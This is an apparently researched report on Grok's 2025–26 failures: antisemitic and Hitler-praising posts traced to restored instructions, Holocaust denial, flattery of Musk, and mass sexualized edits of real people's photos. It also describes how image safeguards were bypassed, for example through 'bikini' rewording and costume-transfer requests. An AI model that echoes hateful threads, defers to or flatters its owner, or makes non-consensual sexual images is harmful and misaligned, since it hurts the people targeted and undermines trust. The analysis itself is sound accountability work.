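xAI's instructions, the posts in the thread and the user's request reach the model as one long text, and it writes a reply that fits all of it. Normally, its training pulls the reply towards the manner of a helpful assistant, even if the thread is ugly. An antisemitic post is then something to answer or decline to answer. But an instruction to reflect the tone of the post turns the post into a model for the reply.

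In the thread under Torba's post, Grok's input would have included an extremist's delight at its earlier remarks, followed by a question that called Jewish people a "problem". Reflecting that tone meant accepting the question's premise. The third instruction discouraged the safest replies, because a brief objection is not very engaging and a neutral summary repeats what is already there. Another restored line, which xAI did not list among the instructions it blamed, told Grok to avoid "simple reactions". Together, these lines favoured a reply that continued in the same tone and added something new, such as a name.

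The model might still have refused, because its training included examples of refusing hateful requests. But the first instruction, that Grok is "not afraid to offend", left it little reason to withhold an answer for being offensive. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" in order to be engaging.

Once posted, the reply became part of the thread. When the next person tagged @grok, the model received a conversation in which Grok had already praised Hitler, and the most fitting continuation was another reply like it. xAI also described this effect, saying the instructions had reinforced "any hate speech in the same X thread". A single bigoted post could start the process, and the replies could get worse with every question, even if users asked nothing especially clever to provoke them.

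The same instructions would have led Grok to answer a post about someone's cat with a joke about the cat. This may be why so many replies on 8 July were normal, and it suggests how a test using polite requests could miss the fault.

Grok could also repeat its earlier words after finding them through search. A few days later, when the old instructions had already been removed, people asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, and it answered "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison's blog post of 15 July (Willison, 2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the meme about its predecessor.

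### How well the explanation fits

xAI's account explains several things that a general complaint about an "anti-woke" chatbot does not. The dates fit: Grok's answers had tilted to the right over the weekend, but the praise of Hitler came on 8 July, after the update. The damage was also confined to the public account. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, and thezvi had noted on 9 July, before the apology, that all reports described the private version of Grok as behaving normally. A fault in the software around @grok would have exactly this effect.

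The range of targets also fits this explanation. Grok insulted both Tusk and his right-wing opponents, which a bot copying the anger of whoever was asking would be more likely to do than one with a fixed ideology. One of the restored lines was an instruction to answer in the language of the post.

The published prompt's role is harder to determine. People easily confuse its "politically incorrect" line with the restored line about people who are "politically correct", and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* does so too. xAI had published the "politically incorrect" line on 6 July, and it applied to claims that Grok could substantiate. The "politically correct" line came with the 7 July update, set no standard of evidence, and described an attitude towards people.

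xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on the evening of 8 July, which suggests that its staff suspected it at the time. Yet its detailed statement four days later did not mention the line at all. Perhaps the ablations had cleared it. xAI published no results from them, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers tested the old instructions with the July prompt, without it, or both.

The line may not have been enough by itself to cause the posts praising Hitler. It had been in force for about a day before the update, and Grok is not known to have praised Hitler in that time. xAI had put a version of it back by 15 July, and no outburst on the same scale is known to have followed, although the company had by then released a new model and made other changes. On the other hand, the remarks about Jewish executives in Hollywood came before the Hitler posts in thezvi's account, and probably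 before the update. If so, the restored instructions cannot have caused them, and the weekend's changes had already brought Grok close to antisemitism.

thezvi doubted that any such line could explain what happened. He was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" sentence to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have done nothing of the kind, and thought it more likely that xAI had retrained the model. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, made a similar point, that editing a prompt does not generally produce such a total change of personality. He mentioned speculation that xAI had trained Grok on the replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts". Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, took the opposite view, telling Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond.

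Neither critic addressed xAI's full list of restored instructions, which may not have been available when they wrote. The list is much more provocative than a single sentence about political incorrectness, and it includes a line calling Grok "maximally based", which closely resembles Grok's boast about "maximum based output". Retraining also doesn't explain why the private version stayed normal, unless xAI was running a different model there, which is possible but unproven.

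xAI's claim that the underlying model was not the cause may be true of what changed on 7 July, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the change was so destructive. Instructions can only bring out what a model is already able to write. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised by Grok's output, because such models first learn from unfiltered online data.

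Musk made a similar point on the day of the apology, in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025). He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the large general model that a company trains before adapting it for a product. Musk was complaining about left-wing answers as well as Nazi ones, so he was not commenting directly on the 7 July update. But his post is hard to reconcile with xAI's position that the model was not the problem.

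One of the old instructions, the passage describing Grok as "extremely skeptical", also appears word for word in the prompt that xAI published in May. Grok had therefore been using part of the restored set for weeks without calling itself MechaHitler. The line about not being afraid to offend, which xAI later named as a main cause, is the one that Willison found missing from the published prompts. xAI may have used it before it began publishing prompts in May, or left it out of what it published. In either case, outsiders had never had a chance to see it.

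Most likely, Grok's model had learned plenty of hatred from the internet, the weekend's changes pushed the system toward expressing it, and the restored instructions then set off the worst posts. Only xAI has the logs and complete prompts needed to determine how much each contributed.

xAI's statement is weakest on why nobody caught the fault sooner. The company said it runs extensive tests before changing @grok, including trials of the system prompt against "the distribution of personas on X". Either these tests missed a fault that users found within hours, or xAI did not run them on the 7 July update, which added a dozen or so instructions to a public chatbot. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked the company whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs.

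xAI was also slow to act once it knew. It said that staff noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8", so at least three hours passed before they switched the bot off in mid-afternoon. The reason it gave for doing so was "increased abusive usage of @grok", which even in an apology sounds as if the users were the problem.

### Holocaust denial and flattery in November

In mid-November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus rather than mass murder. This is a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The Nazis murdered around a million Jews at Auschwitz, most of them in gas chambers. The Auschwitz Memorial objected publicly, French prosecutors took up the matter, and Grok later wrote that its reply had been wrong.

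Grok had posted the claim beneath a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. The reply looks like another case of Grok echoing the thread, but xAI had said in July that it had deleted the instructions that caused such replies. Other causes are possible, including denialist material that Grok found through search or learned in training. Neither xAI nor X is known to have explained the post.

Later that week, users noticed that Grok was praising Musk excessively. It ranked him above the basketball player LeBron James for "holistic fitness", wrote that he could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match, and compared his intellect to Leonardo da Vinci's. Users then asked about increasingly ridiculous contests for fun, and Grok kept choosing Musk. Many of the replies later disappeared. On 21 November, Musk wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting", which means wording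 a request to draw out a response the developer does not want.

This reasonably describes the sillier examples, where users knew what they would get. It doesn't explain why Grok was so easy to push into praising Musk in particular, or why a plain comparison with another celebrity could be enough. A simple test of the claim would be to ask the same questions with another billionaire's name in place of Musk's and see whether Grok flatters him too.

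xAI had met a related problem four months earlier. In July, it admitted that when people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject, in order "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. The users who had fun with Grok in November may have been exploiting a deference to Musk that the company already knew about.

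## How did Grok come to publish sexualized images of real people?

In the winter of 2025–26, X users asked @grok to undress people in photos, and it posted more than a million sexualized images in reply. Users needed no workaround to do this with the image-editing feature that xAI had released in March 2025. Journalists had reported this kind of abuse as early as May 2025.

### From an editing tool to a craze

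Grok had been able to create images from written descriptions since August 2024. In March 2025, users noticed that they could also edit an existing image by describing the change. Social Media Today reported the feature based on a user's post of 22 March, and The Decoder reported that xAI was rolling it out without an official announcement. At about the same time, X users became able to call @grok into a conversation.

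Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, reported that by May some users were replying to women's photos with the words "remove her clothes". @grok answered in the thread with a picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie, or sometimes with a link to a Grok chat that would produce one. It refused to make people fully nude. In one refusal, it cited privacy and consent, although it had just edited the same woman's photo to show her in her underwear. Grok's safeguard therefore depended on how much the picture showed, not on whether the woman had consented.

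In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, Newcombe writes that the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya and quotes a Grok reply acknowledging "a gap in our safeguards". Digital Camera World later recalled that, after the reports, Grok began answering similar requests with "I can't help with that". This suggests xAI knew about the problem in May and was able to reduce it.

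In August 2025, xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for adult content. It had some limits on depicting real people. For example, it would not generate images of a pregnant President Trump, according to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025). But Jess Weatherbed of The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used it, without asking for nudity. The anti-sexual-violence organization RAINN quoted her in its warning about the mode, *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

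Other campaigners warned in a letter that month that xAI was one small step from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" (realistic fake images of real people). Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) quotes the letter and one of its signatories, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group The Midas Project, who said they had called the product "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

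Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, traces the winter scandal to Grok Imagine. The link is uncertain, because users reached its Spicy mode through Grok's own site and app, and nobody has shown that @grok used the same settings.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that requests on X to undress people increased throughout December. Its timeline lists a 28 December apology from Grok for sexualized images of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. The next day, according to The Independent, X added an "edit image" button that worked on any photo on the site. Users had already been making these requests for months, although DW presents the button as the start of the problem. The button may still have given many more users the idea.

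On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from @grok in the nine days before these posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them, a fourteenfold increase. Musk's posts probably caused some of the increase, though the new button had arrived only two days earlier and the trend was already growing.

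It is less clear why @grok complied after refusing such requests in the spring. xAI may have loosened a filter or changed the image model, or "put her in a bikini" may have got past a safeguard built to catch "remove her clothes". Neither X nor xAI is known to have published a technical explanation like the one xAI gave for the antisemitic posts of July 2025.

### How many images @grok posted

AI Forensics published the first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). It covered 20,000 images that @grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January for about 8,500 users, collected without selecting for content. A Google Gemini model classified each image by what it showed. In this classification, 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

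The best-known figure from this analysis is that 2% of the images, about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes people in ordinary clothes, and the ages are a model's estimates. Bouchaud reviewed these images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the whole sample. Some cases began with a teenager asking @grok for a harmless picture of herself, for instance as a ballerina. Other users then asked for sexualized versions under the same post, and @grok made them.

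On Friday 2 January, Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok from around midday on the US East Coast. It counted 102 attempts to have people edited into bikinis, mostly aimed at young women. @grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in another seven. Most of the requests had disappeared within 90 minutes, which made it hard to establish what happened in the other cases. The count suggests that @grok was ignoring or refusing many requests even at the height of the craze, but the sample is very short.

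Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined the images @grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", or about 160,000 in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Indicator mistakenly gave 6,700 as the total for all 24 hours. Oh's count covers a single day during the craze, so it can't be extrapolated to the whole winter, and "sexually suggestive" is a broad category.

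Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That proportion implies about three million sexualized images in total. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of 23,000. Because the sample had so few of these, sampling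 error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for any mistakes about age.

The Center did not measure consent, although people often describe the three million images as non-consensual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at users' requests, so its total includes images of people Grok invented from a text description. The Center also counted any photorealistic picture of someone in swimwear.

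The three big estimates are fairly consistent when converted to images per hour. Oh's is 6,700, the *Times*'s about 8,300 and the Center's about 11,400. The Center's should be the highest because it also counted men and children. Some smaller figures came from narrower searches. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates online abuse, found about 1,600 requests in one hour on 7 January, but CIR explains in *Grok’d* that it had to search by keyword because X limits access to its data.

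The latest and strictest estimate comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). The researchers sampled about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyze 50,041 in which it had produced an image. They counted a case only if a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had made it. An AI model flagged 2,643 candidates, and one member of the team confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analyzed. Excluding 57 cases in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves, the share was 2.94%.

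The two studies counted different things, so their figures don't show that the problem shrank from 65% of images to 3%. Fontana and colleagues' data also all comes from after X restricted the feature in January, with no earlier sample for comparison. Their final count relies on one person's judgment because they wanted to limit how many people had to look at the material. Even so, they found new cases throughout the five weeks, and nine users accounted for a fifth of them.

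### Grok's own site and app

Most of these counts cover only what @grok posted in public. AI Forensics also reviewed about 800 items recovered from Grok's site and app, where the images and videos were much more graphic. Wired reported on 7 January that almost 10% of the items appeared to show photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity.

This is probably the most serious finding, but it is also the hardest to generalize from, because the 800 items were only the ones that someone could recover. The 10% is therefore not an estimate for everything people made with Grok, and only xAI could say how much more of this material there was. The ages are again judgments from appearance, and the people in photorealistic images may not exist. AI Forensics later described a review of 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and it reported suspected images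 of minors to the French authorities.

### Why this differs from the text failures

Grok's sexualized images usually had one identifiable victim, whereas its abusive text mostly targeted groups, such as Jewish people or a football club's supporters, although it had also targeted individuals like Will Stancil. Fontana and colleagues found a single target in 86% of their cases, and about 81% of all targets appeared to be women. Many victims were not famous; AI Forensics' model recognized a public figure in only 6% of the December images.

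Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw users asking Grok to put her in a bikini and assumed it would refuse. Grok complied, and when she protested on X, other people asked for more explicit versions. She told Reuters that she felt shame "for a body that is not even mine". The pictures would have humiliated her even if everyone who saw them had known they were fake, so a correction could not repair the harm the way it can repair a false claim about Hillsborough.

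In January, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported that the British charity's analysts had found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that were criminal under UK law and appeared to have been made with Grok Imagine. Users of a dark web forum had boasted of using the tool to make them.

CIR explains that UK law makes it an offence to share AI-generated intimate images of adults without consent, including images that expose someone through underwear or transparent clothing. It says these were the most common type in its sample. An ordinary bikini picture might fall outside that definition, so the estimates of sexualized images don't show how many were illegal.

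The failures also had different causes. xAI blamed the July posts on old instructions that an update had accidentally restored. In the image scandal, the feature worked as designed, changing photos as users asked. AI Forensics argues that xAI cannot call the misuse unforeseeable, because simple requests were enough to produce the images. The reports from May and the letter from August support that argument.

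X and xAI had combined their products in a way that made the abuse much easier. As Fontana and colleagues describe it, someone who wanted to make such an image used to need a special tool, a photo of the victim, a private place to generate the result and somewhere else to publish it. On X, the photo was already there and @grok published its edit as a reply, so one short post was enough to create and publish the image. In AI Forensics' sample of 50,000 posts mentioning @grok, 95% were replies, and nearly all of those were under someone else's post. X could have let people decide whether strangers could use @grok to edit their photos.

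Filtering requests by their wording would also have helped, but perhaps less than it seems. CIR found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated phrases, which would have been easy to block. Fontana and colleagues describe requests that are harder to catch. A user might ask for a shorter hem or a different pose, or attach a picture of a costume and ask Grok to transfer it to the woman in another photo. Such requests can be worded innocently, so a filter would have to check the images too.

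xAI had also chosen to allow some sexual content. Musk said that Grok was supposed to permit "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Under that policy, Grok has to tell real people from imaginary ones. This may be difficult when a user types a description, but a photo that someone has posted of herself is an easy case.

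### What Musk and the companies said

Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. On 2 January he responded with laughing emojis to bikini edits of famous people, including himself, and said he "couldn't stop laughing" at a toaster in a bikini. When one user compared X to a bar full of women in bikinis, he replied with another laughing emoji. By then, French ministers had reported the images to prosecutors.

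Reporters who asked xAI about the images got an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Reuters received it after asking about sexualized images of children, and the Associated Press received it a few days later. X did not deny that the images existed.

On 3 January, Musk warned that people using Grok "to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as those who upload it. X's Safety account repeated the warning and said that X removes illegal material, suspends accounts permanently and works with the police where necessary. It offered no apology for what Grok had done, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted. ("CSAM" is child sexual abuse material.)

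Users were partly responsible, and the threat of a ban might have deterred some of them. But the comparison with uploading is incomplete, because an uploader already has the illegal picture, whereas here xAI's model made the picture and xAI's chatbot posted it. The warning also did not help women whose pictures were degrading but lawful. Musk had similarly blamed users when Grok praised Hitler in July and when it flattered Musk in November.

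On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. He did not mention the images, and nobody outside X can tell how much of the traffic they brought in. When the UK government raised the possibility of a ban a few days later, Musk accused it of wanting "any excuse for censorship".

X changed its tone on 14 January, when it announced that @grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. The same day, Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" made by Grok and put the number at "literally zero".

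This was a narrow denial. The 30 images Bouchaud had found mostly showed bikinis or transparent clothes, so Musk could dismiss them as not "naked". His statement is harder to reconcile with the Internet Watch Foundation's report, which described topless images of girls as young as 11. The charity said only that the images appeared to come from Grok, and Musk may not have read the report, but his companies had had six days since its publication to look into it.

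## Which safeguards changed after each episode, and did they hold?

Most of the safeguards held only in part. xAI and X changed something after nearly every episode, but they usually fixed the fault that had just caused trouble, and the next failure had a different cause. The clearest success is that @grok stopped flooding X with sexualized images after January 2026. Much less is known about xAI's July 2025 promise to ban hate speech before Grok posts, the safeguard most relevant to the racist posts of March 2026.

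### Review, monitoring and published prompts in May 2025

When xAI explained Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, it announced three measures, according to the website TechYes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".

The review rule addressed a real weakness, because xAI had blamed unapproved changes twice in three months. No further unapproved edit is known, which is some evidence that the rule worked, although outsiders cannot see who approves changes at xAI. The rule did nothing to stop changes that the company wanted, such as the 6 July instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, which xAI added after Musk had announced an improved Grok. The rule may also have missed the 7 July update, which restored old instructions through other software,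 so Grok's instructions changed without anyone editing the prompt. We don't know whether anyone at xAI reviewed that update.

The monitoring team's first public test came eight weeks after the announcement. The faulty update went live late in the evening, and the bot kept running until the next afternoon. A team on duty all night should have acted sooner, unless the extremist replies only began that morning.

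In March 2026 such a team would have had much longer to act. Users had been collecting "vulgar" posts for days before Sky News reported on them, and the only posts X is known to have removed are ones that a broadcaster or a football club had flagged. xAI may have disbanded the team by then, or told it to look for other things.

Publishing the prompts let outsiders check the instructions xAI gave Grok, though it could not stop a bad reply. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* called it "something genuinely interesting" in an otherwise awkward apology. It proved useful in July, when Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the nonprofit CivAI, was explaining xAI's latest prompt change to Fortune by the 8th. The New York Times later used earlier versions of the prompts to test how Grok's answers had shifted.

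The published prompts did not help with the worst of the July posts, because xAI had never published the line it blamed most. Willison urged xAI to update the collection automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, and called the existing manual process "clearly not adequate for the job".

Even a complete and current collection of Grok's written instructions would show only what xAI wanted it to do. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) warns against confusing written instructions with how a system performs. For example, an instruction to refuse hateful requests would not show how often Grok obeyed it.

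### The prompt edits of July 2025

xAI edited Grok's instructions at least four times in July 2025. It added the "politically incorrect" line on 6 July and removed it on the evening of 8 July, after Grok had praised Hitler. On 11 July, according to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times analysis, it told Grok to be more independent and "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July it went back to an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

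xAI's most visible change to Grok's text lasted a week. Restoring the line may not have mattered much for safety, since the line alone was probably not enough to cause the Hitler posts. But the sequence shows that xAI still wanted the effect the line was meant to have. In the Times's tests, the July updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions by 11 July, the day before xAI apologized. Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two on 11 July, when it called the earlier idea "subjective fluff."

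The tests also show that this kind of control is limited, because Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination despite xAI's instructions about the media. The instructions did have an effect, since a business version without them gave much more neutral answers. In July xAI was using the system prompt both to adjust Grok's politics and to make it safer, and an edit made for one purpose could undo the other.

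Another edit dealt with Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In the new line, which Willison reproduces, xAI told Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". To stop Grok 4 from giving its surname as "MechaHitler", xAI told the model not to trust other people's descriptions of it on the web or X, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked", which suggests that the first wording was not enough.

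These were the easiest of xAI's text fixes to check, because anyone could read the old and new wording on GitHub and then ask Grok 4 the same questions. But at least one of the changes was in a file named for Grok 4, and xAI keeps a separate prompt for the @grok bot, so that change may never have reached the public account.

xAI itself regarded the instruction about Musk as a stopgap. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025) quotes a comment in the prompt saying that a fix to "the underlying model is in the works". xAI is not known to have announced that the fix was ready. Grok's flattery of Musk in November did not, strictly speaking, break the July instruction, because xAI had told Grok not to borrow Musk's beliefs, which is different from telling it not to flatter him. A model that no longer deferred to its owner would probably have done neither.

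In its apology of 12 July, xAI also said it had removed the old code behind the Hitler posts and "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse". Refactoring means reorganising software, usually without changing what it does, and nobody outside the company could check what xAI had changed. Deleting the old instructions seems to have worked, since Grok is not known to have praised Hitler on that scale again. The Auschwitz reply in November may be an exception, because it too echoed the post above it.

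### Has xAI kept the published prompts up to date?

xAI promised in the same apology to publish the new prompt for the @grok bot, and it did publish one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed a prompt for the bot among those xAI had made public, along with prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and a feature that explains posts on X. It also recorded a commitment by xAI to keep the collection regularly updated.

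xAI did so for a few months. A copy of SpaceXAI's public code page from late October 2025 dates the last update to 2 September. The latest known update came on 18 November, the day after xAI released Grok 4.1. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks code projects, showed nothing newer at the end of May 2026, and neither did the company's own page in September. xAI therefore published no prompt change after Grok's flattery of Musk on 20 November, after the image scandal or after the racist posts of March 2026.

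xAI probably kept editing its prompts but stopped posting them, though it may have had nothing new to publish. Between November 2025 and September 2026 the company released Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6. The first prompt it made public began "You are Grok 3 built by xAI", and if xAI still writes prompts that way, each new model would need at least a new opening line. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. He had studied xAI's published prompts closely the previous summer, so he may have decided that they no longer counted, or he may have forgotten them.

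Because of this gap, outsiders cannot tell whether a new instruction had made @grok more likely to write insults by March 2026, or whether xAI added one afterwards to prevent them. They also cannot compare the posts with a detailed account of how Grok is supposed to behave. Some developers publish such a document, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found none for Grok in July 2026.

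### Limits on images from January 2026

The first restriction on images limited who could make them. On Friday 9 January, @grok began telling users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit pictures, which had been free on X up to a daily limit. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made pictures for non-paying users. The "edit image" button on X also still worked without a subscription.

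The restriction did block free accounts, as any user with one could check. But it didn't limit what the images could show, and subscribers could still ask @grok to undress people. Paying by card makes a user easier to identify, which may have deterred some people, but nobody has published figures showing how many.

On 14 January, X announced a restriction on what Grok could produce, banning edits that put real people in revealing clothing. X also said it would use geoblocking, which switches a feature off by location. According to PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, this would stop Grok from making images of people in revealing swimsuits or underwear in places where such images are illegal. X did not name those places, so a test in any one country could not show whether the company had kept its word there.

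News reports could make the announcement sound broader than it was. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) described the measures as reining in "Spicy Mode", a feature of Grok's own site and app, where the measures had the least effect. According to a timeline by Futurism (2026), reporters at Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge found by the next day that both were still producing photorealistic nude images of real people, including in the UK.

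X called its changes "technological measures" and did not say whether they worked through training, a filter on requests or a filter on generated images. Outsiders could only test the results, and Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports the most careful of the early tests. Nine reporters in the US and UK, six of them men, gave the Grok chatbot photos of themselves and each other fully clothed. They asked for sexualized or humiliating versions and told Grok that the people shown had not consented.

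The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced the requested images in 45 of 55 cases between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade someone. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 cases.

The rate fell from 82% to 67%. xAI may have tightened its safeguards between the two rounds, and Reuters had asked it for comment five days before the second, but neither X nor xAI would say. With so few requests, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Grok clearly refused only seven of the 24 requests that failed, with a message describing them as inappropriate. For others, it did not respond, returned an error, or made pictures of different people who appeared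 to be invented.

The reporters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Ordinary commercial safeguards could evidently detect such requests at the time. The reporters also told Grok that consent was missing, so it did not have to infer this. In May 2025, Grok's refusals depended on how much of a person's body a picture would show, and this still seems to have been true of the chatbot eight months later.

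Reuters did not ask for full nudity, and it tested the private chatbot, where the January announcement had promised the least. But it found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing "the same flood" of sexualized images.

The ban did not hold completely, even in @grok's public replies. All the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed date from at least five weeks after X announced it. In early January, X had threatened to permanently suspend people who made illegal images with Grok. The images in those cases may not all have been illegal, but acting early against the nine most active users could have prevented roughly 300 of them.

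The protection also seems to have been uneven. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) called the safeguards "flimsy" because they stopped the more obvious requests and missed others. Most of the publicity in January was about women and girls. xAI may have built its safeguards around those cases, which would help explain why men had less protection, but the company has not described how it built them.

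By 19 March xAI had also limited Grok Imagine to subscribers on the website and in the app, closing the gap that Bloomberg had pointed out ten weeks earlier. Like the first paywall, this reduced the number of people who could make sexualized images of someone else but did not change what a paying user could get.

Reports of such images were still appearing in June. *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) summarizes a Wired investigation that reviewed hundreds of links on Grok's own web domain. Dozens led to explicit fake images or videos of celebrities and US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of this material may predate the January restrictions, in which case it shows that xAI had failed to take it down rather than that Grok was still producing it. But Salvatico also reports that people were still using Grok to create non-consensual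 pornography.

The January measures therefore worked best against the most visible abuse. They greatly reduced what @grok posted under women's photos, but much of the private production of abusive material continued.

### What do the March 2026 posts imply about the ban on hate speech?

On 8 July 2025 xAI said it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Eight months later, according to Sky News, @grok was posting racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. Either the ban had failed or it never did what xAI's wording suggested.

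The football posts don't help determine which, because even a perfect hate-speech filter could have allowed a joke about the Munich air disaster. Only the posts about religion are relevant to the promised ban on hate speech. Sky did not publish them, and a filter might reasonably allow an attack on a doctrine while blocking one on believers. But if Sky's description is fair, the ban should have stopped these posts.

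It follows that in March 2026 xAI did not have a check that reliably kept religious hatred out of @grok's replies. Several explanations remain.

xAI may never have built a filter at all. "Taken action to ban hate speech" could describe an edit to the system prompt, or the decision that day to switch off Grok's text replies, which certainly stopped the hate speech. Four days later the company described its fix as removing old code and reorganising the system, which is a different remedy. The model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, which list no hate-speech filter, both came out after the promise. A company that had recently built one would have had good reason to mention it.

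Or the filter may have been narrow. In July 2025 xAI was under pressure over antisemitism and praise of Hitler, and a filter written in a hurry might have covered little else. Fernández's letter to MPs in April 2026 partly fits this reading, since he wrote that xAI had filters on "certain risk categories". The Auschwitz reply of November 2025 also partly fits, because it was a calmly worded falsehood about typhus that a filter looking for slurs would miss. But Grok would have posted the same reply without any filter, so the reply doesn't show that a narrow one was in place.

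A filter with the right scope can also miss some hateful posts. If users had asked for 10,000 of them and a filter had stopped 99%, 100 would still have appeared, which could have been enough for a news report. Nobody knows how many such requests failed in March, so a filter may have worked most of the time, although X and xAI have never offered that defence.

xAI may also have had a working filter and later lost it, either in the July 2025 reorganisation or in a move to a new model, or removed it because it blocked too many acceptable replies. Establishing this would require evidence that the filter once worked, and no outsider is known to have tested @grok for hate speech in the weeks after the promise. The relative calm that followed is weak evidence of a working filter, because deleting the old instructions would have had the same effect.

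Finally, xAI may have switched the filter off for insults that users requested. The known examples from March all followed such requests, and Musk was publicly enjoying Grok's roasts at the time. But any chatbot with weak safeguards is most likely to produce abuse when users ask for it, so the pattern would look much the same without an exemption.

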